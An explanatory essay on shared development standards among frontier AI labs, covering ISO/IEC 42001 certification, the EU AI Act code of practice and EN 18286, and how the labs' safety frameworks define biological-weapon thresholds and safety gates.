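# Shared Development Standards Between AI Labs and the Assurance They Give

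## What would the labs agree on, and who would rely on it?

A shared development standard is a set of rules that several AI labs agree to follow when they build and test their models. The labs that matter most here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others that train the most capable ("frontier") models. Each lab has its own way of testing new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, and of publishing the results in a document called a model report, model card or system card. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) found little consistency in what the labs disclose about their tests, and proposed a common standard for reporting chemical and biological tests.

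In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Shared rules could cover which tests a lab runs, when in development it runs them, what it writes down and who signs. Two labs that follow the same rules may then feel able to accept each other's results without repeating the work. Whether they should depends on what the rules can guarantee.

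### From the training decision to release

Standards bodies sort rules by what they govern. *Types of standards*, a glossary from Croatia's national standards body, HZN, distinguishes process standards, which set requirements for a process, from product standards, which set requirements for a product. In AI, a rule that a testing team gets at least 20 working days to examine a new model is a process standard, because it governs how people do and record their work. A rule that a model may not go on sale if it scores 60% or more on a virology test is an outcome standard, because it governs the result and lets the lab choose how to reach it.

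The 60% rule is an illustration, but the 20 days come from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Other process standards are far more general. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI work, directs organizations to define and document how they verify their systems but, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), does not prescribe a method.

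A staged gate is a checkpoint that a model may not pass until it meets stated conditions and someone signs off. One place for a gate is before pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic came close to this in November 2026. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks because it wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security". (Alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its developers intend.) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out the company's steps towards slower development, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key passage. The delay was only part of a gate, because the passage gives no measure by which an outsider could tell whether alignment or security had improved enough.

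Developers who sign the European Commission's chapter then run lighter tests during training, at "trigger points" they choose. They may define these points by elapsed time, computing power used or stage of development.

Full testing produces documentation, which is everything the lab writes down about the model, including its design, the tests, the scoring and the safeguards. An audit trail is a narrower record, with dates, of who did what on which version of the model. The lab keeps it so that others can check it later. One entry might show that on 3 March two named engineers ran a virology test on a particular version with its safety filters off, and that it scored 52%. The audit trail lets a reader retrace how the lab reached the conclusions in its documentation. Signatories of the European chapter must keep their descriptions of tests and safeguards for at least ten years after the model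 goes on the market.

The same chapter also requires a developer to determine, by criteria it has written itself, that a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it. Otherwise the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. It must also give the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, a report that justifies its decision and lists the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification.

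All this work is supposed to give people outside it assurance, which means justified confidence that a safety claim is true. A regulator gains some assurance from learning that an independent team with full access to the model repeated the virology test and got the same score. Receiving a thick report may make the regulator feel better without justifying any more confidence in the claim.

### Which results, and who relies on them

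The "results" that labs might exchange range from test scores to entire models. Test reports give scores. Safety findings are discoveries about how models fail or how to prevent it. For example, OpenAI (2025) ran its own tests on Anthropic's Claude models and found that they resisted one kind of trick prompt better with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Incident reports describe harm that has already happened. Signatories of the European chapter must send the AI Office a first report within two days if their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within ten days if it was involved in a death. Model weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and whoever holds them can run, copy and alter the model. A lab that builds on another's weights takes on more than one that relies on a test report, because it inherits any flaws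 in the model that nobody has found yet.

A lab might rely on another's result to save itself the work, or to judge whether its own precautions are unusually strict or lax. Regulators have to compare models from several companies. Amodei wants legislation to include risk assessments, testing and auditing, which would be hard to enforce if every company reported in its own format. Most customers cannot test for weapons-related abilities themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, argues that harmonized practice allows "meaningful comparisons" between organizations' assurances.

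There is good evidence that comparisons go wrong without it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three labs had used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory protocols. OpenAI had its models choose a single answer from a list, and its new model o3 tied with the older o1 at 59%. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must pick out every correct answer. When SecureBio ran both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation later, so OpenAI had not ignored it, but a reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that virology skill had stalled, when the score on the harder format had risen by about a quarter.

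The case also shows how much outcome standards depend on process standards. With a pass mark of 50%, o3 would have failed in one format and passed in the other.

How much a reader needs from the procedure depends on who sent the report. Rival labs fear being misled by each other, because each has commercial reasons to make its model look safe. They also fear being overtaken while they wait at a gate. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A standard shared by rivals therefore has to let each lab check the other's claims and require both to wait.

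In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI warned readers against exact comparisons. For example, in one test of whether models stick to their instructions under pressure, it reused prompts that its testers had developed against OpenAI's own models. The Claude models beat o3, which OpenAI said was to be expected because the prompts targeted its own models. OpenAI concluded that more standardization would make later rounds of testing easier.

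Allies are labs that share a project or an owner, such as two research groups inside one company or partners who train a model together. Neither gains much by deceiving the other, and a common boss can inspect their files. They want a shared procedure mainly so that "tested" means the same thing at both labs and neither repeats the other's work.

The European Commission's chapter treats a developer's own models differently from other developers' models. A developer may skip outside testing of a new model if it is no riskier than a "safe reference model" that has already been assessed. The drafters assumed that developers know their own models well enough to make that comparison. This may be generous for a large company, where the people who test a model and the people who deploy it can be far apart. To use another developer's model as the reference, a developer needs all the information it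 would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the weights, so a rival's test report would not be enough.

### Lab A reads Lab B's report

Suppose that Lab A wants to build Lab B's new model into a joint product. Lab B sends a report with the conclusion that the model gives no serious help to a novice trying to make a dangerous virus. The evidence is a score of 52% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. Lab B had registered beforehand that anything under 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would count as strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. (The threshold comes from a specimen that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to show what good reporting looks like.) To rely on this, Lab A must believe four things:

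1. The procedure is adequate, so that a model able to give serious help would have scored 60% or more.
2. Lab B followed the procedure.
3. The record is true.
4. The model that Lab B tested is the model in use.

A standard is adequate if doing what it requires would keep risk acceptably low. An organization conforms to the standard if it does what the standard requires. A lab can fully follow an ineffective procedure or skip half of a good one. The European Commission's chapter distinguishes the two by requiring developers to assess both "adequacy" and "adherence" when they review their safety frameworks, the policies by which they manage severe risks. Developers must do this review at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and they carry out both assessments themselves.

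A common standard helps most with checking conformity. It gives Lab A a list to compare with Lab B's report. Without that list, Lab B could write "we tested thoroughly" and mean anything by it. STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria, ranging from the number of test questions to how the graders worked. When Reed and colleagues marked the three labs' reports against it, they found seven criteria that no report met, including a full account of the methods testers used to draw out a model's abilities. The labs had written those reports before STREAM existed, so the gaps don't mean they broke a promise. Lab A could find such gaps by reading Lab B's report, but it couldn't tell from reading alone whether Lab B did what the report describes.

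A standard can only partly ensure that a lab's record is true. Under the European chapter, a developer must hand over at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. Under STREAM, a lab may leave out hazardous details if an independent party has seen them and vouches for them. Both rules make a false report harder to write, but neither prevents one, and in the European case the developer draws the samples. McCaslin and colleagues cite the example of Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars even though the industry had official test procedures.

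A standard can also require Lab B to name the exact version it tested and the safeguards that were active at the time, as STREAM does, but it cannot show that the deployed version is the one in the report. A model can also effectively change while its weights stay the same. The European Commission's chapter lists new tools and more computing power per answer among the changes that can call for a new report. If Lab A connects the model to a web search that Lab B's testers never gave it, Lab A itself has caused the mismatch between the report and the product.

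Agreement between labs does least to support the belief that their tests are adequate. If every lab had used the single-answer virology format, their scores would have been comparable, but all of them would have missed the difference between o3 and o1. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can satisfy STREAM even if the tests in it are "highly flawed", and they warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. They aim to give outsiders enough detail to spot the flaws. A stricter standard could also set the test format, the pass mark and the effort testers must put in, but somebody would have to know the right values. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a field without stable scientific consensus, in which most AI-specific standards date from before general-purpose models.

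As a rough illustration, suppose Lab A is 90% sure of each of the four beliefs, and the doubts are independent. Its confidence that all four are true is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. If inspection and good records made Lab A certain that Lab B followed the procedure, told the truth and tested the right model, that figure would rise only to 90%, because Lab A would still be only 90% sure of the procedure itself.

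Supporters of common procedures can accept that ceiling and still consider the increase from 66 to 90 very valuable. They can add that adequacy improves only when people can compare results. Only a fixed format, run on both models, revealed what o3 could do. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that people can evaluate consistent practices and improve them over time.

Critics answer that conformity to common procedures is easy to demonstrate, so labs and auditors will concentrate on the paperwork that shows it, and readers will mistake conformity for adequacy. Even *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits of the leading companies, warns that such audits could "devolve into a checkbox exercise" and that traditional standards take years to update while AI capabilities change within months. If the critics are right, a shared standard could leave Lab A worse off than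 no standard, because the familiar format would lead it to skip the virology test it would probably have run itself if the report had looked unfamiliar.

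## What do the ISO/IEC standards require, and what does a certificate show?

Suppose that Lab B sends, along with its virology report, an outside auditor's certificate stating that the lab conforms to ISO/IEC 42001. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published this standard, *Information technology* (2023), in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, which means that it governs how an organization sets policies, assigns duties, checks itself and improves. It applies to organizations of any size that provide or use AI products, including both a frontier lab and a dental practice that buys AI scheduling software.

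### Clauses 4 to 10

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. An organization must implement all of them to be certified, according to *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, an article from IAPP, a trade body for privacy professionals. The standard has the same layout as ISO's standards for quality and information security, so a company that already follows one of those can extend its system.

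Clause 4, on context, requires the lab to identify its own role (developer, supplier, user) and the outside pressures on it, including law and competition. The lab must also list the people and organizations with a stake in its work and what they require of it, then decide which of those requirements its management system will address. It also sets the system's scope, which may be the whole company or only one division. If the scope is one division, "top management" in the rest of the standard means the people who run that division.

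Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to adopt an AI policy, provide resources, and assign someone to keep the system in line with the standard and report on its performance.

Clause 6, on planning, matters most for safety. The lab must write criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, then assess its risks, decide how to treat them, and assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. The standard does not set the threshold for acceptable risk. One lab could release any model that scores under 60% on a virology test, and a competitor could set its limit at 90%. Both would have risk criteria and could earn the certificate.

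Clause 7 covers support: staff, skills, communication and documents. Documents include records of results as well as instructions, so an audit trail falls under this clause. Clause 8, on operation, requires the lab to carry out its plans and to repeat its risk assessments at set intervals and after significant changes.

Clause 9 requires the lab to measure its performance, audit itself and have top management review the findings. If the lab finds that it has broken a requirement, clause 10 requires it to repair the damage and remove the cause. Suppose an internal auditor finds that a team released a model without running the virology test. The lab would have to run the test and also find out why the team skipped it. If the reason was that nobody had the authority to delay a launch, the lab would have to give someone that authority.

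The standard also requires labs to judge whether their measures are effective. ISO/IEC defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organization does what it planned and gets the results it planned, so a lab can count as fully effective even if its plan is weak.

### The controls in Annex A

The clauses describe a system for making decisions, and Annex A lists measures, called controls, that an organization might adopt under that system. Mohandas, in an article for the association Women in CyberSecurity, counts 38 controls under nine objectives. The controls include a channel through which staff can report concerns, records of where data came from, event logs, and documented ways of verifying that an AI system works. Annex B adds about 25 pages of guidance on implementing the controls.

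An organization may leave out controls it does not need and add its own. It records these choices in a statement of applicability, which lists every control it considers necessary and gives the reason for each inclusion and exclusion. The statement must also reflect all the risks the organization has identified.

The controls a frontier lab adds itself would matter a great deal, because Annex A was written for AI in general and contains no test for help with biological weapons. Lab B could add a control that forbids release until an outside team has run the virology test in its harder format. An auditor could then check whether Lab B had followed its own rule. But if Lab B never identified the risk, the statement would include neither the risk nor a control for it.

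Lab A would learn more from this statement than from the certificate, because the statement shows what Lab B has committed to doing. But the standard does not require a lab to publish it. Even a complete statement would not show whether the controls work. The standard's definition of a control, adapted from ISO 31000, includes a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

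### What the risk and impact guides add

Three other documents help organizations do the assessments that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. They give only guidance, so an organization cannot be certified for following them.

ISO 31000, last revised in 2018, is a guide to managing risk in any field. An organization following it sets its criteria, identifies what could happen, analyses how likely and how serious each event would be, compares the results with the criteria and decides what to do. It then monitors the risks and keeps records. The guide defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice are usually the organization's own.

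ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, applies that process to AI. It describes sources of risk that a general guide would miss, such as systems whose workings nobody can explain, high levels of automation, and flaws in training data. It also relates risk management to the stages of an AI system's life. ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to it for advice on how much risk to accept.

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives organizations guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect people and societies, including when to do the assessment, who should take part and when to repeat it. The written assessment should cover the system, its data, the setting in which people will use it, who could benefit or be harmed, and how someone might misuse it.

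In the virology case, a lab that considered only its own objectives might list "lawsuits and loss of reputation" as the risk of releasing a model that helps people make viruses. An impact assessment would require the lab to record that members of the public could die. The lab would still have to decide for itself how to test the model and which score should stop the release.

### From application to yearly visit

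ISO and IEC write standards but do not issue certificates. That is the work of certification bodies, which are usually private companies that the applicant pays. An accreditation body, often a national one, checks the certification bodies in turn. The general rules for auditing management systems are in another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and they produce the following sequence:

1. The lab and the certifier agree on the scope, and the certifier works out how many days the audit needs.
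2. In a first audit stage, auditors review documents such as the AI policy, the risk assessment, the statement of applicability and the lab's internal audits. They judge whether the lab is ready to go on.
3. In the second stage, usually at least partly on site, they interview staff and examine records to see whether people do what the documents describe.
4. Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The lab must first correct any major failures.
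5. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a calendar year for a smaller surveillance audit, and the lab needs a fuller audit to renew.

Auditors look at samples, so they can miss problems. Suppose a lab ran 100 safety tests in a year and broke its own procedure in five. If the auditors pick ten tests at random, there is a 58% chance that they see none of the five. They would do better by choosing the riskiest tests, but they would need to know which those are.

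That takes expertise, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is meant to ensure that certifiers have it by adding AI-specific requirements to the general rules. A certifier must show that its audit teams understand AI technology and the risk and impact assessments they are auditing, and it must allow enough time for the work. The auditors do not have to test models themselves, but the requirements guard against teams that can audit a management system but cannot tell a careful model evaluation from a careless one.

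### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification on 13 January 2025 and described itself as one of the first frontier labs to obtain it. The certifier was Schellman Compliance, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States. Schellman did this work about six months before the publication of ISO/IEC 42006, which contains the final rules on auditors' AI expertise.

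The announcement refers to "our AI management system" without naming the models, products or teams it covers. It directs readers to Anthropic's Trust Center, a web page for security and compliance documents, for the certificate itself. Anthropic's entry in a public registry, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), gives no scope either. By contrast, Salesforce, a business software company, announced that its certificate covered Agentforce, Einstein and Slack AI, so customers can at least see which products the audit covered.

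Scope matters more for a frontier lab than for most companies. A management system that covers only the sale of a chatbot to businesses could leave out the teams that train the model and test it for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's announcement doesn't suggest that its scope is this narrow, and the key elements it lists include design, development and "rigorous testing and monitoring". But before Lab A accepts any lab's certificate as evidence about virology testing, it should read the scope and confirm that it includes the testing team.

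Anthropic presents the certificate as "independent validation" that it has a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks. That is close to what an auditor can establish, but "comprehensive" is stronger than the standard supports, because the lab decides which risks to list. Anthropic also hopes the certificate gives the public "further assurance" of its commitment to safety. Submitting to yearly audits shows some commitment, but a committed lab can still release a dangerous model by mistake. The announcement does not claim that the certificate shows Anthropic's models are safe.

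A management system certificate also stays valid when the lab's models change. Certificates run on a three-year cycle, so Anthropic's would last until about the start of 2028 if the surveillance audits go well, while frontier labs release new models every few months. The certificate is therefore very little evidence that the model in use is the one that was tested.

### What certifiers can fairly promise

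*What Are the ISO 42001 Requirements?* (Sajewski, 2024), written for the certifier Schellman, states that an applicant must bring its AI management system into line with clauses 4 to 10. On that description, a certificate shows that the applicant has the required kind of system and uses it. Salesforce made a stronger claim when it told its customers that certification shows its AI practices meet "rigorous global benchmarks". The word "benchmarks" is misleading, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no performance level that an AI system must reach.

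Even this modest claim is useful, because an auditor can read internal records and question staff, which rivals would seldom let each other do. The auditor can find out whether the person named as responsible for a release knows about the job, whether the lab repeated its risk assessment when it planned to, and whether it fixed the problems found last year. Auditors also return, so a lab cannot put its records in order just once. These checks give Lab A reason to believe that Lab B follows its own procedures, provided that the virology tests fall within the certificate's scope. They do not show whether certification changes what organizations achieve, but researchers have measured this for older management standards.

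Lab A's other doubts remain. The auditors check that Lab B applies its own risk criteria, but they do not set a limit on risk or test the model. If Lab B reports a score of 52% on questions about viruses, an auditor might confirm only that a record of the test exists and that the right manager signed it. The standard also doesn't require the harder question format, so an auditor would have no basis in it for objecting to Lab B's use of the single-answer format.

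ISO/IEC 17021-1 reflects these limits by forbidding certifiers to let clients put the certification mark on products or laboratory test reports. Lab B may therefore announce its certificate but should not put the mark on its virology results. Lab A would make the same mistake if it trusted the 52% figure more because Lab B's management system had passed an audit.

Labs could make their ISO/IEC certificates more informative by using clause 4 of the standard. Suppose that several labs agreed to run the virology test in the harder format and to give an outside team 20 working days with each new model. Each lab could list this agreement among the requirements that its management system addresses, and add matching controls to its statement of applicability. The auditors would then have something specific to check, and the certificates would carry comparable information. The labs would have to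 supply the safety rules themselves, and their frontier safety frameworks are the obvious source.

### Why the EU wrote a separate standard

The European Union had to decide whether ISO/IEC 42001 was good enough for its AI Act. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for example in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Article 17 requires companies that provide such systems to have a quality management system.

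*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act's objectives or approach. International AI standards tended to protect the objectives of the organization using AI, whereas the Act protects individuals. They also focused on the organization, while the Act treats an AI system as a product that must meet requirements before it is sold.

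If a company's hiring tool wrongly rejects disabled applicants and the company measures risk by its own objectives, it may accept the risk because it expects complaints to be rare and cheap to settle. Under the Act, the relevant risk is the harm to the applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 does require an assessment of impacts on people, and JRC judged some of the standard's clauses worth reusing, but the company itself decides which impacts are acceptable.

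The brief also called for clearer and more prescriptive requirements, with tests to show that safeguards work. A single set of pass marks was not expected to cover every high-risk system. For accuracy, for example, providers were to choose their own measures and thresholds and then show that these were appropriate. This is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001, because a provider has to defend its threshold as well as apply it.

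The resulting standard is EN 18286, from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organizations that work together. The public draft of October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), defines quality as fulfilling legal requirements. Its scope is a set of AI systems and the boundaries within which the quality system applies, so a reader should be able to tell which products it covers. It has sections on design, testing, changes to a system, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. In the draft, verification confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation also confirms that those requirements are adequate for the system's purpose. For example, verification would check that a system passes a 60% limit, and validation would also check that 60% is the right limit.

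CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The citation gives companies that follow the standard a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume that a company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they show that it does not.

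CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called the standard the first harmonized standard for the Act and said it "changes everything". The draft, however, covered risk management only if the provider also had a risk management system that met Article 9 of the Act. It left the details of that system, and of data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity, to companion standards. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave companies more time to prepare by postponing the duties for high-risk systems, which now begin in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

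In March 2026 CEN also approved ISO/IEC 42001, unchanged, as a European standard. National standards bodies must therefore adopt it, but the approval does not give it the presumption of conformity, which depends on a citation in the Official Journal.

The new standard helps the exchange between Lab A and Lab B less than its name suggests, because the Commission's request for standards covered high-risk systems. As JRC notes, the request excluded the Act's separate obligations for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. A lab that sells a hiring tool built on its own model could use EN 18286 for the tool. The Commission's Safety & Security Chapter is still the relevant European document for the model's ability to help someone make a virus.

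## How much do the labs' safety frameworks already have in common?

A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy on how it will find, judge and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more have since made the same promise.

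*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025 and lists nine recurring elements. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the protection of model weights against theft. Only nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability that require stronger safeguards or a halt once a model reaches them. Nine give a timetable for testing, nine give conditions for stopping a release, eight give conditions for stopping development, and seven promise tests that draw out a model's full abilities.

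A common standard limited to what all twelve companies had already promised would therefore contain no thresholds and no rule for stopping. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had much more in common, because each of their frameworks contained all nine elements at that time.

### How a framework works as a gate

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 illustrates the steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each risk it covers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

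Tests then show whether a model has reached a threshold. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had run more tests and was convinced that Astra was at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

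In response to the finding, OpenAI required its strictest security for work involving Astra and extended automated monitoring to every use of the model with tools. Staff have 30 minutes to show that a top-priority alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses.

The last step is sign-off. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards to require, and a board committee provides oversight.

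OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The framework's written gate was only part of the reason. OpenAI also cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and said it needed to go beyond its current framework. Someone who had read only the framework could have predicted stricter safeguards for Astra, but not the two-week pause.

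A few weeks later, on 30 September, Google used its own gate to withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

The labs also apply their safety checks at different points. Google DeepMind reviews the safety argument for a model before an external launch if the model has reached a relevant threshold, and before large-scale internal use if the model could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different safeguards for research, internal use and release. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, whether or not it has just released a model, and adds a separate analysis when it releases one significantly more capable than those already analysed. If two labs agreed to exchange "the latest risk assessment",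 one might send a document about a single new model and the other a document written months before that model existed.

### One biological threshold at three labs

Suppose that Lab A and Lab B each report that their model is below the threshold for biological weapons. The table compares how three real labs word their threshold for helping people with limited skills or resources. The Anthropic column follows the July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The other two columns use METR's quotations from the second version of OpenAI's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Google DeepMind has since released version 3.1, which still has a section on biological weapons.

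| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the threshold | Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production | High | Uplift level 1, a "Critical Capability Level" |
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| How much help | Significant help to make or obtain weapons and use them | Meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
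| Compared with what | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Who is responsible | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group recommends, board committee oversees | AGI Safety Council |

All three describe much the same danger, so a model far below one of these thresholds is probably far below the others. The thresholds are harder to compare for a model close to them, because none of them specifies a test score. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the watchdog AI Lab Watch, points out that OpenAI's threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. One lab could therefore find Lab B's score of 52% on the virology test reassuring while another found it worrying,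 even if both followed their own frameworks. METR notes that xAI and Magic, two other developers, rely more heavily on numerical benchmarks. Their thresholds are easier to check, but their value depends on the quality of the test, as the two virology formats showed.

The shared vocabulary adds to the confusion because labs use the same word for different thresholds. OpenAI calls its higher threshold "Critical". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a Critical Capability Level at Google DeepMind as any level at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model that gave a novice serious help with a known virus could therefore be at a "critical" level at Google DeepMind but only "High" at OpenAI. A regulator who counted each company's critical models would be counting models that met different thresholds.

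"Novice" is just as ambiguous. A biology graduate could be a novice under OpenAI's definition, but Microsoft's framework puts people with a science or engineering education in the "medium-skilled" group. G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, refers to someone with "only introductory biology experience". One lab could test its model on biology graduates and another on people who last studied biology at school, and both could report the effect on novices.

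A lab measures how much a model helps by comparing what people can do with it and without it, so the choice of baseline matters too. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. For its higher threshold, which covers new kinds of weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Some chatbots could already explain a laboratory protocol in 2023, so the same new model would seem to add less under Anthropic's comparison.

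Even a single company may define a term differently in different documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, says that the company's Preparedness Framework may define "catastrophic risk" differently. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and addresses the legal definitions in separate documents.

The lists of risks also differ. Anthropic's current table of thresholds covers biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and the automation of research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, the risk for which OpenAI put Astra at its highest level. Anthropic addresses other harms outside this policy, but a partner that asked only whether Anthropic's model had "crossed a framework threshold" would learn nothing about cyberattacks.

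The three labs have moved closer on the kind of evidence they want. Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured and evidence-based argument that a model's risk is acceptable. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry call for "a strong argument" at each threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a lab continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It treats full safety cases as a long-term goal. A shared format would let Lab A see each step of Lab B's reasoning. But the labs would still have to agree on what makes an argument strong, and Anthropic warns that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment.

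### What 54% says about harmonizing upward

A company could strengthen its framework a great deal by copying its competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study done at the research organization SaferAI, measured how much. It scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each of the 780 scores came with the reasoning behind it and suggestions for improvement.

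Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A lab that matched the best score any company had achieved on each criterion would get 54%.

| Area | Median | Matching the best peer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification (finding the risks) | 16% | 47% |
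| Analysis and evaluation (judging how large they are) | 17% | 39% |

A typical lab could therefore triple its score without inventing anything, and even Anthropic could have gained 20 points. This weakens the excuse that stronger commitments are impractical, because at least one company has already put something similar to each of them in writing. It also suggests that the labs should base a common standard on the best existing version of each rule, which could score 54%, rather than on the typical framework, which would score about 18%.

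Most companies have no executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. They could copy both from a competitor or a bank. Judging how much risk is acceptable is harder to copy, because no company in the industry does it well. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified. Adopting the industry's best existing practices would therefore give much more assurance that a lab follows its procedure than that the procedure is adequate.

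Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and they warn that commitments on paper may not reflect practice. A careless lab with a detailed policy can outscore a careful lab with a vague one, and a lab could get closer to 54% by copying paragraphs from its competitors without changing anything else. They also scored whether a commitment was present, rather than its quality, and some of the scoring was subjective.

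The scores also depend on the choice of criteria, which other experts might weight differently. The study adapted its criteria from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study. Its authors accept that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation. Comparing the companies with each other is more useful than comparing each with 100%, because all twelve were scored on the same criteria.

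Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that it replaced in February 2026, and it has amended the new policy four times since. Google DeepMind added "tracked" levels in April 2026 to catch less extreme risks before they become critical. The company also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) already applies both tracked and critical levels to biological and chemical risks. OpenAI has added its separate legal framework and plans to revise the main one.

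### What frameworks and risk standards each lack

The labs could also borrow from general risk standards, such as ISO 31000 and its AI version, ISO/IEC 23894. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares these and two safety standards, one for medical devices, with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. It finds that the standards contain much of what the frameworks lack, and the frameworks much of what the standards lack.

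The frameworks name specific dangers from frontier AI, such as biological weapons. They also set thresholds and state what happens when a model reaches one. Some provide for outside experts to stress-test models or for staff to report serious incidents, which the general risk standards rarely cover. But many do not define risk, explain why their thresholds are set where they are, or show how test results translate into the likelihood and severity of harm. Most are also unclear or silent on whether the people responsible will have the resources to carry out the policy.

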